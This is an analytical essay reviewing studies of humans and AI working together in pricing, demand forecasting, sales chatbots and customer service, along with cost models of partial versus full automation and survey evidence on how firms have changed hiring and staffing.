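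"Better together" can mean that the worker and the machine together do better than the worker alone, which is what most studies of assistance measure. It can also mean that they do better than either would alone, which is a much harder test and is required for within-task complementarity. How well the pair does also depends on the level of automation, for example on whether the worker can ignore the machine's suggestion.

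### A copy of each salesperson

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) built an automated version of each salesperson at an American metals retailer. The company sells mostly aluminium, often cut to order, to small and medium-sized industrial firms. Metal prices change and orders vary too much for a price list, so its 17 salespeople set a price for every item. They made about 140,000 pricing decisions in 16 months. Customers accepted 57% of the quotes and almost never bargained.

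The company judges prices by their margin, *m*, which is the price minus the cost of the metal, divided by the price. Metal that costs $2 a pound and sells for $3.20 has a margin of 37.5%. For each salesperson, the researchers estimated a separate regression:

$$\log\frac{m}{1-m} = \alpha_i + \rho x + \varepsilon$$

*x* is a list of facts about the order, such as its weight, its cost, the market price of the metal, whether it needs cutting and how often the customer buys. The coefficients in ρ measure how much each fact affects this salesperson's prices, α adjusts for whether customer *i* usually pays more or less than others, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The logarithm keeps the predicted margin between 0 and 1. A version covering all the salespeople together explained 67% of the variation in their margins.

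The regression predicts what the salesperson would charge and does not account for whether the customer accepted. It therefore reproduces the salesperson's habits, good and bad, rather than finding the most profitable price. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping.

A model that copies salespeople's pricing can outperform them because it is consistent. Salespeople at this company tended to charge less after a day on which many customers had accepted their quotes, although those sales were no reason to give the next customer a discount. The model's price did not depend on the previous day. But the model also lacked what salespeople learned on the phone, such as when a customer needed the metal urgently and would pay more for it.

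### What happened when salespeople saw the model's price

The company would not let the model quote prices on its own to customers, so the experiment tested it as an adviser. It lasted eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 items. Salespeople first entered their own prices, then the system randomly assigned each quote to the treatment or control group. For a treated quote, the salesperson received an email showing the model's prices beside their own, and could accept the model's prices, edit them or keep the original ones. For a control quote, the email showed only the salesperson's own prices, so both groups had the same prompt to reconsider.

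Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer report that gross profit per item averaged 11% more in the treatment group ($105.11) than in the control group ($94.16). The gain came from winning more orders. Customers accepted 50% of the treated items and 43% of the control items, while profit on accepted items was about the same in both groups.

Salespeople moved their price towards the model's on 19% of the treated items, where they could see the model's price, and on 14% of the control items, where they could not. The advice therefore changed fairly few decisions. Many told the researchers that the tool might be useful to colleagues but that their own clients were different.

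Some of the 11% gain in profit may be due to chance. Salespeople who saw the model's price kept their original price on about three-quarters of items, and customers accepted 52% of these, compared with 45% of the unchanged items in the control group. Seeing the model's price cannot have made an unchanged price more attractive to customers. Salespeople who saw it revised slightly more items, and these may have been ones that customers were about to refuse. But even if customers would have refused them all, this would explain less than half of the gap. Chance is a likely reason for much of the rest. The overall gain in profit was statistically significant, but a difference that large would still arise by chance about 3% of the time if the advice had no effect.

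### What the researchers simulated

To find out how the model would do alone, the researchers used past quotes to estimate how likely a customer was to accept a given price. They could then calculate

$$\text{expected profit} = (\text{price} - \text{cost}) \times \text{probability that the customer accepts}$$

In an invented example, the metal for an order costs $100. The salesperson quotes $150, which the customer has a 50% chance of accepting, so the expected profit is $25. The model's price is $140, which has a 65% chance of being accepted, so the expected profit is $26. The researchers made this comparison for 11,621 real quotes from the second half of 2016.

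| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Compared with salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople, for every quote | $2.417 million | |
| The model, for every quote | $2.536 million | +4.9% |
| The model for 68% of quotes and salespeople for 32% | $2.606 million | +7.8% |

The 11% gain from advice and the 4.9% gain from automation are not comparable, so they do not show that advice works better. The 11% is a difference in actual profit between randomly assigned quotes over eight days. Every figure in the table is an estimate for a different period, and no customer received a price that the model had set alone. The researchers also did not simulate salespeople who could see the model's price, so the study does not directly compare all three arrangements.

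The simulation may underrate salespeople's performance in the cases where they know most. If a salesperson charged more because the customer was in a hurry, the simulation would treat this as an ordinary high price and underestimate the chance of a sale. Its estimate of the salespeople's total profit was also about 3% higher than what they actually earned. That error is more than half as large as the model's advantage, although the same error may affect the estimate of the model's profit too.

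In the last row of the table, a second model, a random forest, divided the quotes between the pricing model and the salespeople by predicting which would earn more, based on the features of each order and customer. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* describes this in its abstract as two levels of automation, because software chooses who sets the price and then often sets it too. Salespeople tended to do better when an order was unusually large or small, when the metal was unusually cheap or expensive, or when the quote contained many items. According to Columbia Business School, orders from new customers also benefit from human involvement.

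This hybrid divides the labour, with the model automatically pricing about two-thirds of the quotes and salespeople pricing the rest without its help. It earned 2.8% more than the model alone, or about $19 more for every quote that a person priced, before the cost of paying that person. Even this gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the same estimates of what customers would accept to train the rule and to judge it.

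The gains varied with the salespeople's expertise. The company's chief executive had rated ten of them as less expert and eight as more expert. Replacing the less expert group with their own models raised expected profit by $14.85 a quote, compared with $5.21 for the experts. Giving some quotes back to people then added $3.42 for the less expert group and $9.17 for the experts. The experts apparently had more skill that the models could not copy.

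*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments covering more than 700,000 products at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices but staff can override them. In the first, the company blocked overrides that a profit forecast had predicted would do badly, according to *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the research. In the experiments, some overrides hurt results and others improved them, which supports letting people intervene selectively.

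### Forecasting with and without people

The metals retailer had no group of quotes that the machine priced alone. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on sales forecasts that did include a machine-only group. A multinational consumer-goods company was predicting how much one of China's largest online retailers would need of each of 1,888 products. Its forecasting process had six steps, including estimating this retailer's share of national demand and deciding how much weight to give the retailer's own forecast.

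The company assigned each product at random to one of three arrangements and kept it there for 50 weeks:

- **Automation (873 products).** The software carried out all six steps.
- **Adjustable automation (746 products).** Human forecasters could intervene in the two main steps.
- **Augmentation (269 products).** Forecasters worked with the software in all six steps.

The company's 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail. They could ask colleagues about promotions, production plans and other things that the software's data did not cover. The table gives the average forecast error as a percentage of actual demand. Products count as new if the company had launched them less than six months earlier.

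| Forecast | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For new products, full augmentation roughly doubled the error, while the differences between the other two arrangements were small enough to be due to chance. For established products, forecasters improved the short-range forecasts when they intervened in two of the six steps, but not when they intervened in all six. They improved the long-range forecasts most when they intervened in all six.

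Revilla and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information people had and how they used it. An established product has a long sales record, and an experienced forecaster can recognise when something outside that record, such as a coming promotion, will change demand. A new product has little history, and people tend to see trends in random fluctuations, while the software could compare the product with many others. People also tend to overreact to the latest figures, which harms forecasts more when they look only two weeks ahead.

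People made the forecasts for new products worse, even though a new product is a highly unusual case. This seems to contradict the metals retailer's rule of sending unusual orders to people. The likely reason for the difference is that the metals salespeople were talking to the customer and could learn things the model had no access to, while the forecasters had no way to ask the future buyers of a new shampoo. An unfamiliar case is a reason to involve a person only if that person has relevant information that the machine lacks.

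The experiment has no group of products that people forecast alone, so it can show whether people improved the software's forecasts but not whether they forecast better with the software than without it. The augmentation group was small because the company limited the extra work for its staff. If about a quarter of the group's products were new, as in the whole sample, the large errors for new products come from only about 70 products.

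In the long-range results, it is puzzling that the software's error was larger for established products than for new ones, although it had more data on the established ones. The researchers analysed the last of the 50 weeks, in April 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic may have upset patterns that the software had learned, and people may have been unusually useful that month. The error measure is also puzzling, because Revilla and colleagues partly describe it as a ratio of forecast to actual demand, which would make 100% a perfect forecast. On that reading, augmentation would still come out best for established products and worst for new ones.

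### When the customer talks to the machine

Unlike in pricing and forecasting, customers in a conversation see who does the work, and the choice of comparison matters even more. The largest gain in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* was a 16.3% rise in sales from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. This result compares the chatbot only with no help at all, because shoppers in the control group received an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. That was the platform's normal practice, since it reserved its human agents mainly for people who had already bought something.

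The researchers also studied shoppers served by human agents, and others who started with the chatbot and moved to a human if it could not resolve their question. The effects they report imply the following average spending per shopper who asked for help.

| Who answered | Average spending |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.69 |
| Human agents | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, then human agents if needed | $2.11 |

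In the study that comes closest to a full three-way test in sales, the chatbot and the human agents did about equally well. Because spending varies so much between shoppers, the data are consistent with the chatbot selling anything from about 6% less than the humans to 14% more.

Shoppers with access to both the chatbot and human agents spent 11.5% more than those with only human agents, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers see "strong complementarities" between the chatbot and the staff, but that would require the combination to beat the chatbot alone too, and they do not report that comparison. Shoppers with both spent about 15 cents, or 7.5%, more than those with only the chatbot, and the reported standard errors suggest that a gap of this size could easily be chance. As at the metals retailer, the chatbot and the staff divided the work. The agents answered the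 questions that the chatbot could not, and had no software advising them.

In other experiments on the same platform, the result depended heavily on what the AI replaced. When customers asked their bank or card company to reverse a payment, the platform's outsourced staff could prepare a careful defence in only a small fraction of cases and used templates for most. An AI agent raised the success rate by 15%. When the platform used AI to rewrite sellers' titles for Google advertisements, the new titles attracted fewer views and clicks than the originals. The researchers suggest that the AI, which had no special training for advertising, left out words that shoppers search for. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% when the existing description had fewer than 50 words, but had no detectable effect when it was longer.

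The sales agent Javo converted as many website visitors as human staff did. Together with the previous study, this suggests that a machine can now match human agents in written sales chats, at least where the customer starts the conversation. Results may differ at other points in a sale, since *Human vs. Automated Sales Agents* (Adam, Roethke and Benlian, 2023) found that customers' responses to human and automated agents change from one stage to the next.

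Telling customers that a person works behind the machine can also change how well the two perform together. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2024) studied hybrid service agents, in which AI answers what it can and employees take over the rest within the same chat. Customers who learned that a human was involved wrote in a style closer to the one they would use with a person. The AI could then handle fewer of their requests, which left more work for the employees. Disclosure may well be right for other reasons, but a company that tests a hybrid without telling customers about the employees could underestimate how many staff it will need once it does tell them.

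### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most were not about sales or service. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The invented refund example at the start of this section has the same pattern.

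The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, although only about a tenth of the results concerned creating content.

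The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them tested language models like those companies use today. Later experiments with such models have given mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone did best, scoring 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it.

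In a second trial, on decisions about patients' treatment, the same group found that GPT-4 did help. Doctors who used it scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who did not, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

### What changes as the machine improves

Whether a person improves on a machine's decisions depends on how often the machine is wrong. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *q* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the person spoils. The pair beats the machine alone only if

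$$q\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

In the refund example, the agents corrected half of the software's errors and wrongly overturned about 8.7% of its correct decisions. The results below assume that these rates stay the same when the software changes.

| Software's errors per 100, alone | Errors per 100 with the agent |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.5 |

With these habits, the agents improve the result only if the software gets more than about 15% of decisions wrong. Agents would probably overrule more accurate software less often, which would reduce the damage. But they would also have less influence on the result, and the few remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

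An earlier version of the metals simulation shows the same shift. Karlinsky Shichor (2018), in *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, estimated the best way to divide quotes between the model and each of 21 salespeople. Letting the model price everything was best for three of them, not using it at all was best for another three, and a mixture was best for the other 15. Together, these arrangements earned 6.8% more than the salespeople alone.

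But Karlinsky Shichor also trained a single model on the past prices of all the salespeople the chief executive considered most expert. That model priced every quote without human help and earned 12.5% more than the salespeople, which was also more than the combination of salespeople and a weaker model had earned. Two other models, each copying one highly rated salesperson, did worse than the salespeople as a whole when applied to all the quotes. Nobody tested a hybrid with the stronger model, so the experts might still have improved on it for some orders.

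The comparison therefore has to be repeated whenever the machine changes. The pricing and forecasting studies suggest that people are likely to keep an advantage where they know facts that nobody has recorded. A better model can remove the benefit of a second opinion based on the same data, but it cannot by itself supply those missing facts. For example, a salesperson who hears that a customer needs the metal by Friday knows something the model doesn't, unless the company records the call and gives the model the transcript.

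## When do firms go on from augmentation to full automation?

A firm that has compared the worker, the machine and the two together still has to compare their costs. Software accurate enough to work alone may cost more than the wages it would save. If so, the firm does better to buy a cheaper system and keep people to finish the work, even if full automation is technically possible. Raisch and Krakowski argued that augmentation can prepare the way for automation, but their cases do not show when a firm would stop short of full automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, by Wensu Li, Neil Thompson and colleagues, gives an answer based on cost.

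### Why the last few errors cost the most

In this economic model, firms pay for accuracy. A firm takes a general machine learning model that someone else has trained and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of the firm's own task. More examples, longer training and a larger model all reduce errors, but each addition helps less than the one before, so improving accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it approaches perfection.

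To measure how steeply, the researchers fine-tuned an image-recognition model in 80 settings, which differed in the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model. They fitted a formula to the results and used it to estimate how much human labour two systems would save.

| Task | Labour saved by a small system | Labour saved by a medium system |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting images into 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
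| Sorting images into 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

The medium system needs four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large. This saves only another 11% of the labour on the easy task and another 40% on the hard task, where people still have to do a quarter of the work.

### How accuracy turns into labour saved

Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert accuracy into working time. Suppose a support agent has to assign each message to one of eight equally likely queues. This takes the equivalent of three yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the number of queues left. Software that narrows the choice to two queues leaves the agent with one question, so it has done two-thirds of the work.

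People make mistakes too, and the software only has to match them. The share of labour it saves is

$$r = \frac{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{req}}}$$

where *H*<sub>task</sub> is the uncertainty at the start, *H*<sub>AI</sub> is what remains after the software has done its part, and *H*<sub>req</sub> is what remains when a typical worker has finished. If agents usually leave half a question's worth of uncertainty, the software in the example saves (3 − 1) / (3 − 0.5), or 80%. If it gets *H*<sub>AI</sub> down to *H*<sub>req</sub>, *r* reaches 100% and the firm no longer needs the agent for this task.

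The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. The researchers cite psychology experiments from the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of the choice. But office work is very different from these experiments. An agent has to read the customer's message whether there are two possible queues or eight, so software that removes two-thirds of the uncertainty may save much less than two-thirds of the time.

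### Choosing the cheapest mix

Let *W* be the wages a firm would pay if people did the whole task, and δ the share of the task that the technology could do at all. If κ is the cost of building and running the system, the firm pays

$$\text{total cost} = (1 - \delta r)\,W + \kappa$$

Higher accuracy raises both *r* and κ. The firm should keep buying accuracy as long as each improvement saves more in wages than it costs. If no system saves more than it costs, workers keep the whole task. If improvements start to cost more than they save before the software is as accurate as the workers, the firm should automate only part of the task.

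In an invented example, a task costs $100,000 a year in wages, and the firm can choose among three systems.

| System | Annual cost | Wages saved | Net gain for one firm alone | Net gain per firm if ten share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $20,000 | 50% | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| Advanced | $60,000 | 80% | $20,000 | $74,000 |
| Complete | $200,000 | 100% | −$100,000 | $80,000 |

A firm on its own does best with Basic, because moving up to Advanced would save another $30,000 in wages but cost another $40,000. If ten firms with the same task split the price of a system equally, each pays a tenth of it and does best with Complete. Advanced is the best choice for groups of two to six firms, and Complete for groups of eight or more. For a group of seven, the two are equally good.

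### How much work is worth automating

Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, the branch of machine learning that interprets images. They examined 420 tasks in 263 American occupations. To find out how accurate the software would have to be, they asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes in these tasks. They call the respondents experts, but recruited them through an online survey platform from people who said they were familiar with the occupation. Each task received about ten answers on average. GPT-4o, a language model, estimated how many categories each task involved and how much of it depended on sight, and five researchers checked its estimates.

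If every firm had to build its own systems, 10.8% of this visual work, measured by pay, would be worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most are too small to recover the cost.

If the whole economy shared one system for each visual task, 99.6% of the pay for those tasks would be worth automating, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points. This would still be less than 4% of all American labour costs, because most work does not consist of visual tasks.

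Full automation also depends on how difficult the task is. Airport security screeners mostly sort what they see into fewer than about ten categories. When firms in the same industry share systems, software could take over 24% of screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists may have to tell about 250 species apart, and software could save only about 6% of their time, all of it through partial automation.

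The model holds wages, the amount of work and the list of tasks fixed, so it cannot show whether cheaper service would bring in more customers. It also treats people and software as perfect substitutes, although the pricing and forecasting experiments showed that a person can add information the software lacks or make its answers worse. The survey of error rates dates from late 2023, but human error rates have probably changed less since then than the software has.

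Applying the results to customer service is harder still. Sorting a message into a queue is like sorting an image, but a reply to an angry customer doesn't come from a fixed list of right answers, so its entropy is hard to calculate.

### Does partial automation last?

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run and "not merely a transitional phase". Their figures support this for firms that build their own systems, where partial automation accounts for more than three-quarters of the labour worth automating, but that share is about 4% when the whole economy shares systems.

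For much of customer service, it is more realistic to assume that a company buys a chatbot from a supplier and shares the development cost with the supplier's other customers. The company still has to pay for work specific to its business, such as teaching the chatbot the company's refund rules and connecting it to billing records. Those costs could keep some small firms at partial automation.

Partial automation may also leave few people doing the work. When firms in an industry group share systems, the partly automated tasks have on average 93% of their visual work automated, which would leave about seven of every hundred people who had been doing that work.

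Lower prices have much the same effect as sharing. In the invented example, a firm on its own would switch to Complete once the price of all three systems fell by more than six-sevenths, or about 86%. Cheaper computing alone would not lower prices that far, because the cost of a system also includes collecting data and paying engineers.

Stronger general models cast more doubt on the claim. If a model can do a task as well as a worker without fine-tuning, the firm does not have to pay for the last few points of accuracy, because the developer already has. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that very large models would easily reach full automation in their setting at reasonable levels of complexity. They left these models out because they were studying systems fine-tuned for a single task. This omission matters more now that agents can carry out whole workflows than it did when the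 survey took place.

### When the cheapest worker takes the whole task

Complete beats Advanced by only $6,000 a year for each of the ten firms. If uncaught mistakes cost each firm more than that, the firms should keep some staff. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) account for such risks in a different model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. Their price of AI includes the expected cost of unreliable work, broken rules and damage to reputation, and their price of a person includes the cost of errors, absence and staff turnover.

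In an invented example, a human agent costs $4 per refund request and software costs $0.50. Each wrong decision costs the company $300. The agent decides one in every 200 requests wrongly, which adds $1.50 per request, and the software decides one in every 50 wrongly, which adds $6. The agent is therefore cheaper, at $5.50 per request compared with $6.50. If the software's error rate halves, its total falls to $3.50 and the company should give it the whole task.

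The change is abrupt because Banerjee and colleagues assume that the costs of human work and software each rise in proportion to the share of the task they do. Whichever is cheaper for one request is then cheaper for all of them. For a single task, a mixture is best only if the costs are equal or if a rule or other constraint requires a minimum of human work. Once software is the cheapest choice, it remains so as long as its cost does not rise and the human cost does not fall.

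This result is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on any firm. The two models' results differ mainly because the models describe different purchases. In Li and colleagues' model, a firm can buy half-accurate software and have people finish each case. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a firm chooses among human and artificial workers, each with a given cost and level of risk.

Real requests also differ, and Banerjee and colleagues accept that such differences can lead firms to use both people and AI. A company might find it cheaper to use software for forgotten passwords and people for disputed refunds. Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky that supports this kind of division. The best policy in that research gave the machine the cases it could predict with confidence and people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the machine's prediction added little,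 partly because they made less effort when the prediction looked confident.

If firms divide work this way, partial automation could last for years while people do a shrinking share of the work. With each improvement, the software would handle more kinds of request, and the change from augmentation to automation would be gradual.

### Tasks that are hard to separate from a job

A firm that fully automates a task may still need the worker who did it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* discusses *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book in which the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that the tasks in most jobs have to be performed together.

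Radiology is the standard example of a job that AI has augmented but not fully automated. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better within five or ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but the country is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain the results and sign the reports.

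Chicago Booth Review names an ageing population, which needs more scans, as one cause of the shortage, so the shortage does not prove that AI created demand for radiologists. The comparison with support agents also has limits, because a customer who has forgotten a password needs only one task done, and nobody has to sign a report. The argument fits long technical problems or large sales better, since the person who diagnoses the problem or negotiates the price needs to know what the customer said earlier.

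### Less hiring and few layoffs

The models describe what firms should do if they know their costs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives evidence of what firms have done, drawn from 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring.

Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and dismissed the people who held them, while five had dismissed employees who firmly resisted using AI. Nine had cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that a few companies said AI had led them to hire more.

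Of the AI uses for which interviewees described a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by removing tedious work.

Neely (2026) writes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Neely also quotes the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow, who told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". Executives have a reason to say this, because investors usually like to hear that costs will grow more slowly than sales.

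A fall in hiring does not show that firms have moved from augmentation to automation. One company in Anthropic's study gave its document reviewers an AI tool that it hoped would double their output. It cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%, but people would still review the documents.

The gain was harder to get than the company expected. According to Huxiu, some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten. Managers found it difficult to persuade staff to accept twice the workload and considered handing out gift cards.

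Employees may also resist helping to build their own replacement. Companies often need their experts to write instructions for the AI, design the workflow and judge the results. One interviewee compared cooperating to building their own coffin. Raisch and Krakowski's route from augmentation to automation depends on this cooperation, and the interviews suggest that a firm cannot assume its experts will cooperate, especially if it gives them nothing in return.

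New companies can avoid the problem by never hiring the experts. Founders and managers at six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average. The chief operating officer of one said nearly all its back-office work could be automated, and spent 90% of the operating budget on AI and 10% on people. Automation may therefore spread partly because new firms replace older ones, without any firm going through augmentation first. However, these are the founders' and managers' own guesses, and nobody can observe the staff they would otherwise have hired.

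Anthropic sells the product it asked about, and interviewing current customers would miss companies that tried Claude and gave up. Anthropic also benefits if the public believes that AI raises output without causing layoffs. Faisal reports that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. The interviews are good evidence of how firms reduce hiring, but the figure of two-thirds comes from 58 chosen customers and can't be used to estimate how many firms in general have done so.

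### Anthropic's own sales staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of itself, reports that Anthropic closed more sales per representative as AI agents spread through it, and that a smaller share of its technical vacancies were for junior staff. Tracking the same employees over time, the researchers also found that output rose as people adopted new tools.

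The sales figure is hard to interpret because each representative will close more sales if more customers want the company's product, with or without an agent. Following the same representative over time does not remove this problem, because demand may have grown over the same months.

By August 2026, the agents that employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A firm in this position can move towards automation without deciding to, like the company whose approver has too many contracts.

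### What customer service leaders report

Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 275 leaders of customer service and support departments. Gibson (2026) reports the results in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* and interviews two Gartner analysts.

| Response | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Cut the number of human agents because of AI | 21% |
| Froze hiring | 45% |
| Moved agents to other parts of the business | 39% |
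| Moved agents to different roles within service and support | 71% |
| Used forced reductions | 20% |
| Rehired people after earlier reductions | 7% |
| Plan to rehire within 18 months | 11% |

Among organisations that had cut agents because of AI, the average cut over the previous 18 months was 16.7%. If the other organisations made no cuts because of AI, the average across all 275 was about 3.5%. That average weights small and large departments equally, so it does not measure the share of agents' jobs that disappeared.

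A hiring freeze can shrink a support centre quickly without layoffs because turnover is high. If 60% of agents leave each year, as industry estimates suggest, a centre with 400 agents that hires nobody will have 160 after a year. The cuts in the survey were much smaller, so most of the freezes were probably brief or partial, or applied to centres with lower turnover.

The Gartner analyst Kathy Ross describes a trap in which companies "cut fast, rehire later" because they counted on results that the software had not yet achieved. Gartner predicts that half the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. About a third have already rehired, if all the organisations that rehired had made their cuts because of AI. The survey does not establish that they had, and some may have been reversing cuts made for other reasons. Companies that rehire may also bring back only some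 of the staff they cut, such as five out of fifty.

Gartner sells advice to leaders like those it surveyed, and a warning against moving too fast makes that advice more valuable. The leaders also judged for themselves which cuts were due to AI. They might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid attributing cuts to AI because such layoffs are unpopular. The survey shows what managers say they have done, but it cannot show how many agents they would employ without AI.

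### What unemployment figures can miss

If firms mainly reduce hiring, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first job. In March 2026 Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in highly exposed occupations. But it found suggestive evidence that hiring of young people into these occupations had slowed, which fits the fall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll records.

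Unemployment is a weak test of a hiring slowdown, because a graduate who would have joined a support centre may take a job in a shop instead and never count as unemployed. Anthropic's measure also covers exposed occupations in general, so it does not show what happened in sales or customer service. Payroll and vacancy records for those jobs would be a better test, particularly if they separated new hires from existing staff.

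### Call centres abroad

Call-centre jobs in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to two million. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports these industry-association figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok also notes that unemployment has fallen in the Philippines and India, which do much of the world's outsourced office work.

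Slok's explanation is the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because they made steam power cheaper. Slok argues that AI likewise makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies buy more of them. For the number of jobs to grow, the elasticity of demand must be above one.

The figures do not show that AI caused the growth. Nearly doubling in nine years is growth of a little under 8% a year, and for most of that time companies did not have generative AI. Lower wages offer a simpler explanation. Rogelberg gives a range of about $243 to $1,948 a month for Filipino call-centre workers, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States. The number of Filipino jobs can grow because American companies move work there, even if the total amount of work falls. Slok's comparison also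 starts in 2021, when the pandemic was still disrupting work and unemployment in the Philippines was unusually high.

AI might have helped move the jobs abroad. The software firm's tool improved agents' English and helped beginners most, and a tool like that makes a lower-paid, inexperienced agent abroad a better substitute for a higher-paid one at home. If firms often make this substitution, augmentation could shift employment from Ohio to Manila.

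The companies Anthropic interviewed had often cut offshore contractors first, which seems to contradict Slok. But nine companies are too few to affect an industry of two million workers, and the Philippine figures end in 2025. Contractors are also the easiest workers to cut, since a company can just let their contracts end. The figures for 2026 and 2027 will test Slok's argument better than those from the previous decade.

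### Salesforce and Klarna

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles. Rogelberg quotes him as saying "I need less heads". The size of the cut suggests that Salesforce had gone well beyond helping its human agents. But Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so its own support department also serves as an advertisement for its product. The number of roles cut also does not show how many people lost their jobs, because some may have moved to other work in the company.

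Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a partial reversal. It introduced AI in customer service and cut hundreds of jobs, then found that it needed experts for complicated cases, according to *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026), an article on a Polish telecoms site. The title means "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but Klarna itself claimed in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, not that it had dismissed 700 people. Like Salesforce, Klarna had a reason to impress investors with how much its software could do.

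Neither cost model predicts a reversal like this, because both assume a firm knows in advance how accurate its software will be. A firm that learns about the difficult cases only after its agents have left has to pay to recruit and train replacements. It can reduce that risk by automating one kind of request at a time and checking whether customers come back with the same problem.

A company can hire experts again without going back to augmentation. If software resolves nine out of ten requests alone and people handle the tenth, the company has automated most of its support and kept people for the part the software cannot do.
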